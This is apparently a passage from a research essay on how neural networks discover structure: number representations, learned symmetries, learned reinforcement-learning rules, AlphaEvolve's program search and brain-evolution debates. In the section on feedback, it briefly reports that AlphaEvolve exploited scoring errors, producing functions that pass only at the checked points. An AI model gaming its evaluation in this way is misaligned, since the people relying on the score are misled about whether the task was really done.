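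In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more specifically whether models converge in how they represent numbers. They found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including several non-transformers, and in much simpler systems that only learn a vector for each word. They even found these periods in how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Agreement between models can therefore reflect the habits of the people who wrote the training data.

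Two networks can also show the same pattern without having the same ability. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on identical data. The LSTM had the stronger signal with period 10. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a simple classifier that tried to read a number's last digit from its vector scored 85 for the transformer and no better than chance for the LSTM, because other variation in the LSTM's vectors obscured the periodic signal.

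Whether a model formed a usable representation depended on its architecture, data and training procedure. When the researchers broke the connection between numbers and the surrounding text, the periodic signal remained but became much less usable. Under good conditions, models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters all represented last digits almost perfectly. *Close enough?* (2026) describes related work in which the accuracy of these periodic patterns predicted whether a model would get a sum right.

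In these tests, general networks often find the same useful structure, but that structure may come from human notation, and networks that look similar may differ in what they can do with it. The tests don't show that larger models converge on representations that would be new to people.

### What a model can answer at once

Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition test measures intuition, because the models had to give each answer as a single token. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 per cent of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. Most adults remember that 7 + 8 is 15, but they usually need a few seconds and an intermediate step to add 47 and 38, while Llama does the intermediate work within its layers.

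The fixed number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass. When the gap was no more than one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82 per cent of the questions about months, 92 per cent of those about weekdays and 97 per cent of those about hours. Most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the cycle. Feucht and colleagues found that even on month questions it got wrong, Llama had often computed the right sum, which was present inside the model in 63 per cent of their tests on these questions. For example, when asked which month comes twenty months after October, it reached 30 but failed to convert that into June. A person who loses track halfway through a mental calculation can write down 30 and continue, and a language model allowed to write out its reasoning can do the same.

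Larger models can do much more in one pass. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave models competition-style mathematics problems and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, he estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in a selective American school competition about three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are uncertain because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate them instead of timing people.

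By the standard used for Go, this isn't superhuman, since the same students could solve most of these problems with enough time. But if people also had to answer at once, hardly anyone could solve an unfamiliar three-minute problem. Someone who has seen a very similar problem before sometimes can, and a language model has been trained on a large part of published mathematics.

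## Structure found by machines instead of people

In most cases so far, people knew the structure of the domain, had plenty of data from it, or both. In an unfamiliar domain, they may have neither. Suppose doctors wanted a machine with an intuition for how the hundreds of species of bacteria in a patient's gut will respond to a new drug. Nobody knows which symmetries or conserved quantities govern the response, if any do, so engineers would have little structure to build into the machine. A general network would need examples, and each one would require a patient to take the drug and give samples for weeks.

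A machine might instead find the structure, which engineers could then build in. This would fit Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery. Teney and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tuned curves on one dataset and reused them in new networks. Other researchers have tried it with symmetries, learning rules and whole programs.

### Learning which symmetries hold

A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when it leans by 20 degrees, but turned upside down it becomes a 9. Augerino, a method that *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) introduced, learns from the training data how far such a symmetry extends. It transforms each input in several ways and averages the network's answers,

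f̄(x) = average of f(g·x) over transformations g in the range θ,

and training adjusts the range θ along with the network's weights. A wider range helps on new images but does not lower the error on the training images, as *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) explains, so ordinary training would not widen it. Augerino therefore adds a small reward for width. The range should then grow until the transformed copies start to produce wrong answers.

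*Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) repeated one of the original tests, on images that keep their labels when turned by up to 45 degrees either way. Augerino and a newer method, AugNet, both found the correct angle. But AugNet missed it when the researchers replaced its reward for width with Augerino's, so success depends on a detail that people have to get right.

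People also choose the candidate transformations. When *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) applied Augerino to ImageNet, the range consisted of six numbers, one for each kind of transformation fixed in advance. Augerino also uses the same range for every picture, even though a spider photographed from above can point in any direction while a dog is usually upright.

Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, developed a method that learns how much of a symmetry each layer of a network should keep. In simplified form, each layer computes

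β · f_eq(x) + α · f_free(x),

where f_eq is equivariant and f_free is unconstrained. During training, a small helper network computes a number for each example and for rotated copies of it, and the average difference between the two determines α. If the data contain all orientations equally often, the difference averages out to zero, α goes to zero and the layer becomes equivariant. If some orientations are more common, α can settle at another value. For rotations in three dimensions, two rotated copies are enough, one turned by 90 degrees around one axis and the other by 60 degrees around another, because repeating and combining these two turns comes as close as one likes to any rotation.

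In a test on three-dimensional shapes in random orientations, the unconstrained parts faded away as intended. The final network classified 80 per cent of the shapes correctly, compared with 68 per cent for a network that was equivariant throughout training. Temporarily breaking the symmetry seems to have made training easier. When the shapes were all in a standard pose, some layers kept their unconstrained parts, and accuracy reached 90 per cent.

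The gains on molecules were small. The task was to generate a molecule's stable shapes from its chemical bonds. The score combined the share of known shapes that the network found with the share of its generated shapes that were close to a known one. The new method scored 78.3 when calculated from the reported averages, compared with 78.2 for an unconstrained version of the same network and 78.0 for an equivariant one. The unconstrained version scores slightly higher when calculated from the medians.

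The test with standard poses also shows that the method measures the symmetry of the dataset, which may differ from that of the domain when examples are few or come from a narrow source. A chair lying on its side is still a chair, but the method dropped the symmetry because none of the chairs in that collection lay on its side. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues had to specify which group of transformations to consider, and neither method can find a symmetry that its designers did not include.

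### Learning how to learn

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent's network changes after each experience. A well-known rule from 2015, DQN, trains a network to estimate the future reward from each action, and moves each estimate towards

r + γ · (the best estimate for the next state),

where r is the reward just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Experts arrived at rules like this through years of theory and trial and error.

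Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula for the update rule with a neural network, as they describe in *disco rl*, a summary of their article in *Nature*. The network starts with random weights, so the rule is random at first. Many agents use it at once, each learning a different game. The researchers calculate how small changes to the rule would have affected the agents' performance, adjust the rule accordingly, and repeat. In a 2020 forerunner, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a rule learned from simple tasks such as grid worlds also worked on Atari games.

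The agents also make extra predictions that no designer gave a meaning. After training, these predictions contained information about large rewards in the near future and about how varied the agent's later choices would be. The rule learned to use this information without anyone suggesting it, though people could interpret it afterwards.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections not used to discover it, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search, which produced Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several benchmarks, worked in games with very different images and controls, and improved as the search included more games.

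Independent tests on a much smaller scale gave less favourable results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps with Disco103, with DQN, and with his own rule, also called GREMLIN. The table shows their average scores (higher is better).

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
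| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, a rule about ten years old, did better than Disco103 on four of the six games, including Acrobot and LunarLander, which weren't used in the search for Disco103. The remaining four of the six are Atari games from that search, but Gaspard's agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. Gaspard trained only five agents per game, and DeepMind's Atari tests ran longer, for 200 million steps. Because of these differences, the results don't contradict DeepMind's, but they suggest that Disco103's advantage may not extend to small agents with little training.

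In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) found that one apparent advantage of Disco103 depended on the setup. When Luo reversed the controls partway through a simple ball-catching game, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, scoring 0.52 higher on a measure of performance after the switch. But both rules learn partly from stored past experience, and their stores differed in size. DQN led by 0.09 when the stores were the same size, and by 0.32 when Luo emptied them at the switch. In the original test, DQN had apparently kept learning from outdated experience for longer. In other tests, Disco103 did better in one continuous game and DQN in another.

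Disco103 learned from 103 existing games that people had designed. People also chose the reward in each game and the general form of the rule, and training used 2,048 of Google's chip cores for 60 hours. Gaspard wanted to know whether machines could supply the games too. GREMLIN learned from 16 games made of random neural networks. In each game, one network determines how the game's 32 numbers change after an action, a second defines a strategy that the agent earns reward for following, and a third scores the resulting state. Agents trained with the learned rule did better than agents trained with its random starting version on all 26 games in the study, including the six designed by people.

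Randomly generated experience can therefore improve a learning rule, but GREMLIN still did worse than DQN on all six human-designed games. Gaspard also designed the family of games and kept only those on which a version of DQN could learn something. He completed only one training run, so it is unclear how much more training would help.

### Searching for programs

A search for programs can cover more kinds of structure than a search for symmetries, because a program can describe a mathematical object, a network architecture or a training method. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind system that searches by rewriting code. The system keeps a collection of scored programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model to modify. It then runs and scores the new programs and adds the promising ones to the collection.

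AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of their entries. The usual method uses 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. The saving grows for larger matrices, because each of the 16 entries can itself be a matrix, multiplied by the same method. Applying the method at five levels multiplies two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

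Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement in 56 years "in this setting". The qualification matters because Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications. His method requires that a × b equal b × a for the entries, which is generally false when the entries are themselves matrices, so it cannot be applied recursively.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it started from a minimal skeleton and made 15 rounds of changes to parts including the optimiser, the initial weights and the loss function. A machine redesigned a learning procedure for a particular domain, roughly as Sotala imagined a mind might do when designing its own modules.

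People still had to provide a scoring function, a starting program and, if they wished, background knowledge. That background can matter a great deal. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. One concerned Nikodym sets, in which every point of a finite grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave as many of the grid's q² points as possible out of the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out about q · log q. When the researchers added the hint that about q^(3/2) was possible, it soon came within a constant factor of that and eventually matched it. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number from about 94,000 to about a million.

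Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. They say that setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if only some problems come with an obvious score. Setup in an unfamiliar domain seems more likely to take months than hours.

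*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), an independent comparison, suggests that the elaborate search matters less than how people set up the problem. Each method had a budget of $20 of language model calls for each of nine mathematical problems. In the paper's simple method, a model writes a batch of programs, is given a random selection of those that ran, and writes more. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six of the nine problems, and AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

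For one inequality, AlphaEvolve improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods in the comparison also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. However, the simple methods failed badly on some problems. When the aim was to place as many equal spheres as possible around another in eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 and the simple methods fitted 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more background knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from its search.

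Research on neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks, had already met the same problem. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search was competitive with leading methods when both chose from the same set of possible architectures. People had designed that set using what they knew about good networks. Language models can propose changes outside such a set, but they are also trained on the literature. In an example that Novikov and colleagues use to illustrate AlphaEvolve, the model suggests two ordinary changes to an image classifier, making it deeper and replacing its optimiser with a popular alternative.

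Later systems mostly improve the search. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* describes a system that keeps training the language model on the one problem to be solved, whereas AlphaEvolve's model stays fixed. This could help in domains the model's earlier training barely covered, because the model can learn from its failed attempts. But a person still has to choose the problem and write the scoring function.

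### What evolution builds into brains

Human brains are the best-known product of an automatic search for structure, and people have long disputed how much structure evolution put in them. In his early work, including *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described human intelligence as many interdependent processes, each specialised by evolution. He expected that building a mind would also require designing many different parts, and that no single simple principle would be enough. The codic cortex was one of the parts he thought people could add.

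In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell argues that evolution supplied a general learning algorithm, an initial architecture and a set of basic drives, and that the brain learns most of its specialised circuits. His evidence includes the similar structure of the cortex across regions and experiments in which one region takes over the work of another. If he is right, engineers can get specialised abilities by training large general networks, without having to copy the brain's modules one by one.

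In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that many animals do complicated things with very little learning. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Neither has had time to learn these skills from experience, so evolution must have built much of the ability into the wiring of the brain.

However, evolution cannot have specified every connection. A human brain has around 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, so it can hold only about 1/600,000 of that list. Zador concludes that genes encode compact rules for wiring a brain, and that this much compression favours circuits that work in many situations.

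The same calculation also supports Cannell's view, since a genome that small has little room for detailed knowledge. Zador and Cannell disagree mainly about how useful the brain's wiring already is at birth. Zador's view implies that engineers should look for good initial wiring for machines, either in animal brains or through an outer search that plays the role of evolution, with ordinary training inside it. Disco103 is an example of this arrangement, except that the outer search found a learning rule instead of initial wiring.

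In the classic experiment in favour of general learning, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and in later tests the animals responded to the signals as light. But the cells were arranged less neatly by angle than in a normal visual cortex, so the region's original wiring still mattered.

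To test whether monkeys are born with specialised brain regions for faces, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see any faces (*Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation*, 2017). The monkeys did not develop the usual face regions, but they did develop regions for hands, which they saw often. A specialised region in the adult brain therefore does not show that evolution designed a module for that purpose. But such regions usually form in similar places in different monkeys, which suggests that inherited wiring influences where they develop.

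In *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer criticised the standard examples of flexibility. They re-examined ten well-known studies, including the work on ferrets, and concluded that training or injury strengthens abilities a brain region already had, rather than giving it entirely new functions.

Neuroscience now seems to support a position between Cannell's and Zador's. Much of the brain's specialisation depends on experience, but it develops within an inherited layout that determines which signals reach which region. This counts against both the idea of a separate evolved module for each skill and the idea of a cortex that can learn anything equally well. Engineers can't infer from this evidence how much structure a machine needs, because a machine can train on far more examples than any animal encounters, and because pretraining provides some of what animals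 inherit through evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood.

### Where the feedback comes from

Evolution tested designs on an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. A machine searching for structure in a new domain also needs a way to tell better designs from worse ones, and some fields provide much more of this feedback than others.

Feedback is easiest to get in mathematics, where a computer can check almost instantly whether a set of circles fits in a square, and can check a formal proof line by line. Georgiev and colleagues describe a case in which AlphaEvolve found a general construction of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Another system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction worked, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for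 AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

Even in mathematics, a score can be correct without being useful. In the search for an arrangement in which many cylinders all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on distances worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, which does not change until two cylinders meet, however close they get. AlphaEvolve also exploited errors in the scoring. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the program checks it only at certain points, the search may find a function that is negative between them.

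This search has produced new mathematical objects, but there is little sign that it produces representations that people lack. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding things within reach of existing mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight. Its construction of Kakeya sets in four dimensions was close to one already in the literature. For a problem about Nikodym sets, it produced complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing, and the researchers then found a better construction by simplifying them. AlphaEvolve's strength also comes from search, and it doesn't produce a network that could evaluate a new problem without searching.

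Simulated physics also provides as much feedback as computing time allows. A search could therefore find a faster or more convenient way to represent what the simulator does, including one no physicist has thought of. But people wrote the simulator, and a search that relies on it will also learn its mistakes, which only measurements can reveal. Networks trained on DFT results learn DFT's errors in the same way.

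Laboratory measurements are slow. Novikov and colleagues limit AlphaEvolve to problems that don't require manual experiments. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, and testing each one can take around 100 hours of computing. If each test were instead a week-long experiment, running 2,000 of them one after another would take 38 years. A laboratory with a hundred robots could finish in about five months if robots can do the experiment, but a drug trial can't be sped up this way.

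When feedback is scarce, a search also tends to choose designs that scored well by luck. Suppose a search produces 100 designs, each with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and tests each on only 30 questions. By chance alone, the best score will be about 73 per cent. The search will select the design with that score, which will seem much better than the others even though it is equally accurate.

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when they compared automated ways of designing scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to solve a problem. On competition mathematics, the scaffolds these methods selected scored much worse on new problems than on the problems used to choose them. They also did worse than a simple human-designed scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Repeating each test more times reduced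 the problem, but a field with slow experiments can't repeat them many times.

The most promising way around scarce feedback is to find structure where feedback is plentiful and apply it where feedback is scarce. Disco103 was useful in games it had not encountered, and TabPFN learned to make predictions from real tables by training on synthetic ones. For the gut bacteria, a model could train on millions of simulated microbial communities, then adapt to real patients with far fewer samples than it would otherwise need. Somebody would still have to write a simulator that resembles a real gut in the respects that matter, and only patient samples could show whether it does.
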